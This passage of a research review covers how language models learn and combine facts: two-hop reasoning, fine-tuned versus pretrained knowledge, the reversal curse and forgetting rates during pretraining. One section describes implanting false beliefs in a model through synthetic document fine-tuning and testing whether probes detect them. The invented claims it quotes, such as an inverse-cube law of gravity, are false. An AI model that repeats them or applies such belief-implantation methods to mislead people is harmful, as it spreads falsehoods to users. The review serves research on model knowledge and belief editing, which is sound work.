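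In the "dax" experiment, the model learned both links, from person to city and from city to animal, after its original pretraining, and it could still combine them for new people. So the second fact doesn't have to come from pretraining. But the bridge was a famous city, and the model had learned the city's animal only from sentences that used the city as an unnamed bridge. Llama, by contrast, learned Hay's birthplace only from questions that named Hay. Balesni and colleagues similarly suspect that a network that learns to produce "Hay" as an answer may not represent it in the form needed to look up a birthplace. They don't think this is the full explanation, and they leave the difference between the fictional and mixed cases unresolved.

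All of these results appear only at certain learning rates, and Feng and colleagues concentrated on the rates that worked most reliably. The ranks they report also can't be compared directly with Llama's 20%.

### Is fine-tuning to blame?

If fine-tuning stores facts in a form that models can't combine, models that learn the same kind of facts in pretraining should do better. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, and named a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered about 97% of questions about single facts, but about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" Increasing model size from 124 million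 to 774 million weights didn't help.

The researchers then added sentences to the pretraining data that combined two facts, but only for some of the people. The rest appeared only in biographies, and no relation connected the two groups. After fine-tuning on two-hop questions about three quarters of the first group, the best model scored 0.76 on the remaining quarter. It scored 0.01 on the second group, and none of the nine kinds of added text raised that score above 0.02. The best model still answered 82% of the single-fact questions about the second group correctly, so lack of knowledge wasn't the reason.

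The 0.76 may not show much composition either. The added sentences were about the same people as the test questions, so a model could have memorised some of the combined facts in pretraining and learned only the answer format in fine-tuning. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text creates associations for particular people rather than a general ability to combine facts.

Added sentences that left out the friend's name, as the test questions do, raised the score to 0.54 in ordinary English and 0.71 in a structured data format. Sentences that included the name left it at 0.02. When the name comes before the birthday, the model can predict the birthday from the name alone, so it can fit these sentences without learning to infer the name when it isn't stated. The low score also shows that putting all the names in the same sentence isn't always enough, although Llama benefited from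 shared documents.

So fine-tuning can't be the only cause, since these models learned every fact in pretraining and still failed. But their pretraining was very different from that of a commercial model. The biographies were synthetic, the largest network was less than a tenth the size of Llama 3 8B, and the baseline corpus contained no combined facts, which are common in real text. Karmim and colleagues say they can't tell whether related facts in long, natural documents would have the same effect as their added sentences.

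### Learning each fact twice

Experiments on even simpler data suggest why a model might be able to use a fact on its own but not as a second hop. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) describes a 2024 study of grokking by Boshi Wang and colleagues. In grokking, a network first memorises its training data and begins to answer new questions correctly only after much more training. The networks in the study eventually learned to combine facts that had appeared in two-hop training examples, even in new combinations, but they couldn't combine facts they had seen only on their own.

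The study also found that the networks' lower layers identified the bridge entity and the upper layers used it to look up the answer. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact stored only in the lower ones. They need their own copy, and training doesn't create one if the fact never appears as a second hop. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, from the research group EleutherAI, reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how many facts networks of different sizes can hold. Networks seem to need to learn each fact twice to answer without a chain of thought, but not to answer with one.

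According to Venuto and Venuto, Ye and colleagues found the asymmetry this explanation predicts in 2025. Networks could use a fact as the first hop even if they had never seen it in a two-hop example, but they couldn't use such a fact as the second hop.

Venuto and Venuto removed this limit by changing only the training data. Their network learned facts about 200 abstract entities, with 5% of the facts held out of all two-hop examples. They then showed every fact a second time after a meaningless placeholder, which moved it to the second hop's position in a two-hop question. After long training, the network could combine the held-out facts too. It failed if only the held-out facts appeared in the new format or if the researchers removed the two-hop examples. The network apparently needs both examples of composition and something that makes the other facts look like the ones in those examples.

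Another solution is a looped transformer, which uses the same layers twice and so needs only one copy of each fact. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that looping alone wasn't enough in their set-up. A standard transformer and a simple looped one each answered at most 1.2% of the questions whose bridge entity had never served as a bridge in training. They then designed a network that converts the bridge found in the first pass into the vector for the corresponding word and feeds it into the second pass. This resembles a chain of thought, except that the word never appears in the output. The best versions answered almost all of the questions, which supports the suspicion that a retrieved name is in the wrong form for another lookup.

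However, this happened only when Zhang and Chen trained the networks on the answers alone. Language models learn to predict every token, and when the networks were trained that way, the most successful version reached an average peak of 0.78 and then got worse, ending between 0.14 and 0.86. It could still recall both facts while its ability to combine them declined. So an experiment's result can depend on when the researcher stops training, and the ordinary training objective may not preserve the ability to combine facts even after a network has learned it.

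Longer chains are harder still. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two, three and four hops. The amount of training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Training on easier questions first reduced the need for data but didn't eliminate it.

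### Natural facts in large models

How often large models silently combine real facts depends strongly on the kind of fact, though these small experiments alone would suggest that it is rare. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested 41 models on 7,232 two-hop questions. They counted only cases in which a model could recall both single facts, and they tried to exclude every question that it could answer without combining them.

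When the bridge entity was a country, GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82.6%. One such question was what the national anthem is of the country where a certain university is located. When the bridge was a year, the scores fell to 5.7% and 6.7%. A typical question was who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o reached 92.8% overall, and the type of bridge made much less difference.

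Without a chain of thought, the overall scores were 7.6% for GPT-4o and 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But 6,975 of the questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country, so these averages are weak evidence of models' general ability. The high score for countries also comes from a narrow set of questions, since 101 of the 166 are about universities and national anthems.

The split between countries and years fits the from-scratch experiments. Writers often refer to a country indirectly, through a person or an institution, and then mention its language, capital or currency. A model therefore sees many examples in which a country is the unnamed bridge. Writers rarely refer to a year as the one in which somebody was born and then mention that year's Nobel laureate. Yang and colleagues also suspect that facts about countries appear together, or in combination, more often in training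 data. When they examined the internal activity of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, they found the bridge entity more often for countries than for years.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones do better. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, appears able to answer some questions that chain four or five facts without writing out any reasoning. The low scores on questions involving years may therefore not be a lasting limit. But outsiders can't search Astra's training data, so its results don't settle which facts a model can combine when they never appeared together in its training data.

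### Memorisation and co-occurrence

With real facts, a model may have memorised the whole answer, or it may have seen the subject and the answer together so often that it connects them without using the bridge. For example, a model that merely associates Scarlett Johansson with the United States will answer correctly when asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born.

Such shortcuts are common. Yang and colleagues checked an earlier set of two-hop questions about celebrities and found that for 85%, the subject and answer appeared together in at least one document of a large public corpus. For their own test, they searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together. They also removed questions that a model could answer with the subject left out. These precautions reduced the average score to about a third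 of the score on a similar set of questions without them.

Balesni and colleagues also tested 19 large models on real facts. Without a chain of thought, many of the models scored zero on most types of question. The test excluded some guesses, but it did not exclude questions whose subject and answer appear together in the training data, so memorisation may have contributed to the correct answers.

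The search by Yang and colleagues also has limits, because they couldn't see what most of the models had trained on. But the high scores for countries held up when they extended the check to the whole web with Google Search. For OLMo 7B they had the complete training data in order, so they could be certain the model had never seen the subject and the answer in the same training sequence. It knew both facts in 110 suitable cases and at some point answered 13 of the two-hop questions. In 12 of these, including the anthem question for a university in the Philippines, it learned the single facts before the combination. There are few such cases, but memorisation of the pair can't explain them.

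A looser kind of association is harder to rule out. A university in the Philippines and the Philippine anthem both appear alongside many other Filipino names and places, so a model might connect the two through this cluster without a distinct step for the country. A birth year has no comparable cluster, which could be another reason why years make such poor bridges. The model produces the missing fact either way, but how it makes the connection affects what a developer would have to remove. Deleting the documents that give the university's location would block an inference through the country, but the model could still learn the looser association from many documents that never mention the location.

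The questions that Yang and colleagues kept test a situation close to the one a filter creates, because no known document contains both the subject and the answer. But the pairs were missing because hardly anyone has a reason to write about a small university and a national anthem together, not because anyone had deleted them. A hazardous fact that a developer deletes may have been the subject of many documents, and the related text that remains could give a model more evidence for inferring it.

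Mary's case is probably closer to the birth years than to the countries. *Low Tide* is an obscure novel, and few documents would refer to it indirectly and then mention its language. A model that had to answer immediately would probably fail to connect the interview to the catalogue entry. It would have a much better chance if the corpus said that Mary grew up in the country where a certain school is, because the bridge would then be France.

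## Are fine-tuned facts stored differently from pretrained ones?

Models may fail to combine fictional facts because fine-tuning stores facts in a different form than pretraining does. "A different form" can mean several things. Suppose one model learned in pretraining that *Low Tide* is in French, and another learned it in fine-tuning.

The two models might store the fact in different layers. Researchers test this by freezing some layers during training, as Feng and colleagues did, or by copying a model's internal activity from one layer to another. The fact might also be easier to read from one model than from the other. The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activity on the words "Low Tide" for each language. If the highest sum usually belongs to the right language, even for novels not used to train the probe, the information is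 linearly readable.

Other differences would show up in behaviour. One model might use the fact in further inferences, such as one about Mary, while the other can only repeat it. One might also abandon the fact when a user disputes it, or lose it in further training. Two models can differ in one of these ways without differing in the others.

Fine-tuned and pretrained facts seem to be stored in broadly the same parts of a model, although more detailed evidence points to a difference. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. According to earlier work summarised in *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), the early and middle feed-forward parts add information about the subject of a natural fact, and later layers extract the attribute. Experiments in *How do language models learn facts?*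 (2025) suggest that fine-tuning on new facts also changes mainly the feed-forward parts and leaves attention patterns fairly stable.

### Memorised but not extractable

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) gave an early warning in *Physics of Language Models* that a model can memorise a fact and still be unable to use it. They invented 100,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

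When each person had only one biography, with the attributes always in the same order, the models reproduced the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the new questions. With five differently worded biographies per person and the sentences shuffled, they answered 96.6%. A larger model and up to 1,350 passes over the single biographies didn't solve the problem.

Linear probes suggested why. In one biography, Anya Briar Forger was born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT and works at Meta. When the network had trained on a single biography of each person, a probe that read its activity soon after the person's name could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, but just before the employer's name it was almost always right. The network had apparently learned that someone with this birthday and university works at Meta, rather than that Anya does, which would not help it answer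 a question that gave only her name. When the network had trained on varied biographies of each person, the probe could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them.

All of these facts were pretrained, so the experiment doesn't compare pretraining with fine-tuning. But the condition it identifies, varied phrasing, often differs between the two. The web describes a well-known person in many ways, while a fine-tuning set may repeat one sentence. Lack of variety can't explain every failure, though, because the models that couldn't connect Russ with Showing were trained on 30 phrasings of each fact.

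A real corpus may also help models use facts that appear in only one form. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several varied biographies of some people in the training data, the models became much better at answering questions about people with only one biography. If this carries over to natural text, the many articles about famous novelists could help a model use a single catalogue entry about *Low Tide* better than it would if the entry were in a narrow fine-tuning set.

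Even when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, the fact may be in its weights. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) first showed one copy of a small model capitals in five formats, including questions and dialogues, and showed another copy capitals only as statements. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new, invented capitals, always in sentences like "The capital of X is Y". Both copies could complete these sentences more than 99% of the time. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither copy had seen in this training, the first copy succeeded 97.7% of the time and the second never did. Training the second copy four times as long on the new capitals didn't help.

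The researchers then replaced the second copy's internal activity just before the answer with the activity that the ordinary statement produces. Its accuracy on the list entries rose from 0% to 96.3%, so it had learned the capitals but couldn't retrieve them from a prompt in that format. An experimenter who had tried only the list format would have wrongly concluded that the two copies stored different amounts of knowledge. Practice in retrieval helped even when the facts were false. Earlier training on other countries with the wrong capitals raised average accuracy on two unfamiliar formats from 1.2% to 68.1%.

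### Facts in the wrong layers

*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct case that fine-tuning stores facts where a model can't reason with them. Dai, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned six Qwen2.5 and Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on real facts from STaRK-Prime, a biomedical database, and STaRK-MAG, an academic one. Almost all the facts were new to the models, which answered at most 6% of a sample correctly before fine-tuning.

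In one example, a model learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo. The models recalled at least 98.6% of the biomedical facts they had learned but correctly answered only 7.8% to 18.2% of these chained questions. They got at least 77% right when asked for the one thing that two facts have in common. But the answer to such a question is also the answer to each single-fact question, so a model can get it right without combining the facts.

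To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the network, the researchers used a technique they call self-patching. They ran a chained question through the model, copied the activity on the name in the question from one layer, and inserted it at another layer while running the same question again. This adds no information from outside the model. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose to between 31.6% and 54.2%.

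The most useful activity came from early and late layers and helped when moved into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues therefore propose that the middle layers do the multi-step reasoning, but fine-tuning stores new facts where they are easiest to memorise. Once the model recalls a fact perfectly, the training loss is close to zero, so nothing pushes the fact into the layers that could use it. In some successful cases, the useful information spread through the layers after memorisation until the model answered without help.

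They tested the explanation by adding a second term to the loss:

L = L_answer + λ ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖².

Here h_mid and h_late are the activity at half and three quarters of the network's depth, averaged over the tokens of the subject's name. λ sets the weight of the term. Training holds h_late fixed, so h_mid has to move towards it. The models recalled the facts as well as before, and accuracy on chained questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% in two Llama models.

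This is good evidence that the location of a fact affects its use, but the patched scores overstate how much knowledge was merely misplaced. The researchers used the correct answers to choose the best layers. Inserting activity from an unrelated fact also raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 12.4% to 19.4%, compared with 50.4% for the right activity. The models were also surprisingly bad at written reasoning. With a chain of thought, Qwen2.5 7B answered 39.0% of the chained questions correctly, and its accuracy on the easier questions about a common element fell from 77.4% to 39.8%. Fine-tuning on short answers may have damaged its ability to reason in writing, a problem that has little to do with where it stored the facts.

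The larger gap is the lack of natural facts for comparison in the main experiments. Models also fail to combine most natural facts linked by a year, and those facts might be stored in the wrong layers too. The claim about vanishing loss suggests a real difference between fine-tuned and pretrained facts, since a fact may appear in many contexts during pretraining, including some that require the model to use it. But an obscure fact that appears in three documents gets little of this benefit.

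### The reversal failure

Some failures of fine-tuned facts also appear in pretraining. The best known is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues found by fine-tuning models on invented celebrities (*The Reversal Curse*, 2023). After training on sentences such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time.

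When the model had learned facts in the opposite order, with the name first, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. Neither paraphrases nor examples of other facts in both orders helped. A model can easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so it has the necessary logic.

To see whether natural facts have the same problem, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked for the child of each parent it had named, it succeeded 33% of the time. The researchers call this evidence tentative because they couldn't see GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 may have been trained to withhold information about private individuals. Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry. GPT-4's correct answers about children don't show that it reversed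 any facts, since some web pages name the parent first.

Other evidence supports this. Berglund and colleagues report that Allen-Zhu and Li found the failure in models trained from scratch, and that Grosse and colleagues found signs of it in pretraining by estimating which training examples influence an answer. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that even training on trillions of tokens doesn't remove it, because many facts are so rare that more text doesn't guarantee they appear in both orders. As a remedy, it proposes also training on each text backwards, with names left intact.

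The reversal failure seems to come from training on next-token prediction, which pretraining shares with most fine-tuning. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal test for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. The fine-tuning experiment therefore predicted a real weakness of pretrained models, at least for facts that appear in one order. For example, a catalogue that lists *Low Tide* under the heading "Works in French" teaches a model to predict the title from the language, but a question about Mary requires it to predict the language from the title.

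But the reversal failure was likely to carry over because pretraining and fine-tuning share its cause. Failures with a different cause, such as a narrow dataset or too few contexts, may not carry over.

### Implanted facts that pass for genuine ones

Fine-tuning can also produce facts that behave much like natural ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on articles, textbook passages and other documents that another language model has written as if an invented claim were true. For each claim, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

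The researchers implanted 24 false claims in four classes of plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group, and others concerned earlier events. "Subtle" claims were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They then tested whether the model treated each claim as it treats genuine knowledge.

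The test of generality was whether a model would use the implanted claim without being reminded of it. A model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned models' answers were usually consistent with the implanted claim, though the egregious claims had less influence on practical tasks.

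To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included a falsehood, asked it to find the error in a text that repeated the implanted claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Most claims survived, but some egregiously false ones didn't. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text. Longer reasoning made little difference in another model, Qwen3 32B, though the researchers tested only six claims and at most about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The main tests all involve argument or reflection, so they don't show whether an implanted claim would withstand further training as well as a fact learned in pretraining would.

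The last test used linear probes on the network's internal activity. A probe trained to separate ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a harder test, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and searched for any direction in its activity that would separate false statements from true ones, including the implanted statements. The resulting probes caught most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

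These results refute the general claim that fine-tuning can only store facts superficially, but they don't show that it usually stores them well. Few natural facts have 40,000 documents devoted to them, and the implanted claims typically took hold only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The most convincing successes also came from claims that the original model already treated as plausible. Before fine-tuning, it often gave answers that fitted the false claims about recent events.

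Slocum and colleagues also found that variety mattered when they kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single text were enough for the model to answer direct questions about the claim. Diverse documents made it much better at applying the claim indirectly, which is the ability that matters for reconstruction.

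Traces of the fine-tuning can remain even when a claim passes these tests. Without the web pages and another precaution, the models tended to mention the claim in answers to barely related questions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the internal activity of models trained this way. They found such words for other false claims but not for the claim that a model had learned. The same training weakened the models' ability to tell real things from fictional ones such as Hogwarts. A fine-tuned fact can therefore look genuine when examined alone, even though the training has changed the rest of the network in ways that ordinary pretraining would not.

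### Differences among pretrained facts

Mehri and Schütze show that pretrained facts vary greatly in whether a model can build on them, but comparing fine-tuned with pretrained facts assumes that each group is fairly uniform.

They took relations that models already knew and relabelled the answers at random. For example, if Europe becomes "crab" and Asia becomes "zebra", the new label for Paris is "crab" and for Tokyo "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the labels of some places, presented as emblems in a novel, without mentioning continents. Then they asked for the emblem of a held-out place, such as Munich. The model could get "crab" right only by using something it already knew about Munich.

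Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could read each original relation from the network's activity. The probe compresses the activity on a name such as "Paris" to 16 numbers, *z*, and predicts the continent from softmax(*Wz* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned. The score is the probe's accuracy on names left out of its training, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

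Across 70 relations and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights, this score strongly predicted how well the new labels generalised. Within each model, the linear correlation was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original relation, how many answers and training subjects the relation had, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text. Recall predicted generalisation less well, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74, and much of that correlation came from recall's overlap with readability.

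The strong correlation is somewhat expected, because the probe and the fine-tuned model solve almost the same problem. Both use some places to learn how to sort others into groups, and only the group names differ. But the model could instead have recalled that Munich is in Europe and then translated "Europe" into "crab". Recall should then have been the better predictor. That route requires a two-hop inference, which models often fail to make without writing out the intermediate step.

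The mistakes also suggest that the models used the readable structure. A model that wrongly labels Munich "zebra", for example, has in effect placed the city in Asia. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three in 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. It was among the original model's top three in 11.5% of errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. This evidence is correlational, because Mehri and Schütze didn't make a relation more readable and check whether generalisation improved.

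In Mary's case, a model might correctly state which country each writer grew up in and still be unable to use that knowledge to learn what their native languages are. Such knowledge would be inert, and pretrained knowledge also includes both active and inert facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's work, facts from pretrained biographies ranged from almost useless to almost fully extractable. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that the abilities to recall a natural fact and to recognise it emerge at different points in training, so even knowing such a fact isn't a single state.

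Fine-tuned facts are not always new to the model. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), models learned the identifiers of medical terms more readily if pretraining had already left a weak association between the term and its identifier. Fine-tuning on such a fact partly strengthens an association that pretraining stored.

We can't tell much about what a model can do with a fact just from whether it learned the fact in pretraining or fine-tuning. It matters more how many ways the training text expressed the fact, in which order, and whether anything required the model to use it. A made-up novel that appears in 40,000 varied documents may be a worse stand-in for *Low Tide* than one that appears in a single sentence. None of these experiments trains a model on the same fact in both pretraining and fine-tuning, with the same wording and number of repetitions, so they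 can't isolate the effect of the training stage.

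## How do learning rate, repetition and surrounding data change what is learned?

Fine-tuning typically shows a model a small set of facts in quick succession, whereas in pretraining a model may process billions of tokens on other subjects before it sees a fact again. The learning rate in pretraining also rises during a short warm-up and then declines, so a document near the end changes the weights less than it would have earlier.

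The hidden-city task shows how large the difference in density can be. Each coded city accounts for 5,045 training examples, a fifth of the total. Suppose that an example is 50 tokens long and that someone scatters the same examples through a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The evidence about one city then comes to

5,045 × 50 ≈ 252,000 tokens,

which is about one token in 60 million. Both the length of an example and the size of the corpus are assumptions, although Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, give about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. At even spacing, the model would meet a clue about City 50337 every 3 billion tokens or so.

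The model could still identify Paris, because clues can add up across long gaps if it retains enough of each one until it sees the next.

### Invented passages in ordinary pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) made the most direct measurements of how much a model retains, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*. They resumed pretraining OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights from three points, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They kept the original data, optimizer and learning rate, but replaced a small part of some batches with passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The models are small and old by now, but the conditions are much closer to natural pretraining than those of a fine-tuning experiment.

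GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages in the style of an encyclopedia. The models trained on 40 of them ten times in identical wording, another 40 ten times in different paraphrases, and the remaining 40 once. Repeats came 100 training steps apart, or about 420 million tokens, since each step used a batch of about 4 million. After the first 1,000 steps, the models continued training on ordinary text for another 1,500.

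The researchers tested each passage with 15 incomplete sentences, or 1,800 in all. Five came word for word from the passage, five were rewordings, and five required the model to combine information from several sentences. At every step, they recorded ℓ, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct ending. Their measure of how much a model learns from one reading is called effectivity:

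effectivity = ℓ(θ_peak) − ℓ(θ_before).

Here θ_before stands for the weights just before the reading, and θ_peak for the weights at whichever of the next 50 steps gives the highest ℓ. The researchers allow 50 steps because the optimizer spreads the effect of each batch over several updates. Their other measure, retainability, is the share of the total gain that is left *t* steps after the peak that follows the last reading:

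R(*t*) = [ℓ(θ_peak+*t*) − ℓ(θ_start)] / [ℓ(θ_peak) − ℓ(θ_start)],

where θ_start stands for the weights before the first reading. R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the whole gain has gone.

Log probability jumped after each reading, then the gain shrank until the next one. The jump was largest for exact sentences, smaller for rewordings and smallest for sentences that combined information. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per reading than the smaller one at the same learning rate. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model learns a fact by accumulating many small gains, each of which partly fades.

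Identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of test, but the model also forgot the copies faster. A thousand steps after the last exposure, the remaining gains were about the same. Fine-tuning experiments usually test a model as soon as training ends, when verbatim repetition looks best.

The tests of combination are easier than the two-hop questions about Russ and Hay because all the information came from a single passage, and some of the test sentences are little more than loose rewordings of it. In one, Mars made a historic agreement with one of its moons, and the expected completion is "Deimos", which the passage names in connection with a diplomatic initiative. The researchers also measured probabilities rather than answers, so a gain doesn't mean the model would have completed the sentence correctly.

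### How far apart can the clues be?

The loss was steep at first and then slowed. R fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

R(*t*₁) − R(*t*₂) ≈ *a* log₁₀(*t*₂ / *t*₁).

Because R is a ratio of log probabilities, the probability of the right ending falls roughly as a power of time. For the larger model at 500 billion tokens, *a* was 0.23 for reworded sentences about the paraphrased passages, so the model lost about 23% of its original gain whenever the time since it was last trained on them grew tenfold.

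Chang and colleagues extended these lines to find the interval at which R reaches zero, which they call the learnability threshold. They argue that if a fact recurs at longer intervals than this, its gains can't accumulate, however long pretraining lasts. The table converts their fitted values for the paraphrased passages into tokens, assuming base-10 logarithms, the only base that fits their decay constants. It also shows how many times a model would need to read a fact, at even intervals, to stay within the threshold over a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

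| Test sentence | Threshold, batches of 2,048 sequences | Readings needed | Threshold, batches of 128 sequences | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 234 billion tokens | 64 | 2.8 billion tokens | 5,400 |
| Reworded | 87 billion tokens | 172 | 2.5 billion tokens | 6,100 |
| Combined | 759 billion tokens | 20 | 1.9 billion tokens | 7,900 |

With the large batches of normal pretraining, the clues about City 50337 would be well within the threshold. At a gap of 3 billion tokens, the formula gives

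R ≈ 0.23 × log₁₀(87 / 3) ≈ 0.34

for reworded sentences, so about a third of the gain would remain when the next clue arrived. This estimate is fairly safe as an account of forgetting, because the researchers followed the models for 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens. Forgetting alone therefore gives little reason to expect the hidden-city result to disappear in pretraining, despite the enormous difference in density.

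The thresholds are much less certain. They lie at least ten times beyond the longest observed gap, and the straight line can't continue forever, since R would eventually become negative. The estimates also vary a lot between checkpoints. For reworded sentences, the estimated threshold is 275 billion tokens at the early checkpoint, 87 billion at the middle one and 295 billion at the late one. Chang and colleagues add that the real threshold probably depends on how many related facts the corpus contains.

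If Mary had left 300 letters, evenly spaced in the corpus, they would be 50 billion tokens apart, which is within all three estimates. Fifty letters would be 300 billion tokens apart, just outside them. But the invented passages state their facts, and the tests cover the same facts each time. Mary's letters each contain different mistakes, and the model would have to retain what those mistakes have in common. Nobody has measured whether a model forgets such an unstated pattern at the same rate as a stated fact.

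Batch size has a surprisingly large effect. Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the model learn more from each reading but forget faster, and the threshold for reworded sentences fell from 87 billion tokens to 2.5 billion. Some of that drop occurs because the smaller batch means sixteen times as many updates for the same amount of text. Counted in steps, the threshold fell only from about 21,000 to 9,400. For combined sentences it fell from about 181,000 steps to 7,300, so small batches seem to be especially bad for retaining the knowledge needed for reconstruction. Fine-tuning often uses small batches, but it gives a model little time to forget. The same batches would seriously hinder a model if the clues were billions of tokens apart.

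### Do more heavily trained models learn less?

Chang and colleagues found that a model learned about as much from a reading after 1.5 trillion tokens as after 170 billion. The larger model's learning rate had fallen from 0.00028 to 0.0001, which could have hidden an improvement, so they trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, this time in batches of 128. They still found no improvement. The exception was the smaller model's earliest checkpoint, which learned erratically, so a model may need some minimum amount of pretraining first.

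Their explanation of forgetting is weaker. In the main experiment, the latest checkpoint forgot the identical passages more slowly than the others. The researchers attribute this to its lower learning rate, because the difference vanished at the constant rate. But the difference also largely vanished when they used small batches and kept each checkpoint's original rate. The change in batch size could therefore be responsible, so these experiments don't establish how the learning rate affects forgetting.

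Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, seem to contradict the finding that the stage of pretraining matters little. They report that models late in pretraining learn new facts less well, and they trace this to the feed-forward parts of the network, which compute

FFN(*x*) = *f*(*xK*ᵀ)*V*.

The output is a sum of the rows of *V*, weighted by *f*(*xK*ᵀ). If *pᵢ* is row *i*'s average share of the contributions across many texts, the layer's knowledge entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*. It is high when many rows contribute and low when a few dominate. It fell steadily during pretraining in both OLMo models. Training changes a row in proportion to its contribution, so Kim and colleagues suggest that when a model from late in pretraining learns new facts, they repeatedly change the same few rows and overwrite one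 another.

To compare checkpoints, they trained each one further on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, with the invented passages, including those about Mars, mixed in. The table shows the percentage improvement in the average log probability of the correct endings for the 1-billion-parameter model. The token counts are approximate conversions from training steps.

| Learning rate | From 0.5 trillion tokens | From 1.5 trillion | From 2.3 trillion | From 3.1 trillion |
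|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| 0.0004 | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| 0.001 | 17.3 | 15.7 | 10.7 | 5.0 |

Kim and colleagues concentrate on the middle row, where the decline is clear. But almost all of it comes after 1.5 trillion tokens, where the experiments of Chang and colleagues stop. Over the range both studies cover, the improvement falls only from 25.2% to 24.8%. The studies also measure different things. Effectivity is the gain just after a reading, whereas the improvement in the table is what remains at the end of the run, after any forgetting. When the final checkpoint read a passage only once, the probability of the correct endings was lower at the end of the run than at the start.

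The decline also depends on the learning rate. At 0.0001, the final checkpoint learned slightly more than the earliest one. A rate of 0.0004 is close to the highest in this model's original schedule, and by the end of pretraining the model had long been training at much lower rates. The sudden increase probably damaged the late checkpoints more than the early ones. The two studies are therefore compatible, since a late model can learn new facts about as well as an earlier one if the learning rate stays low.

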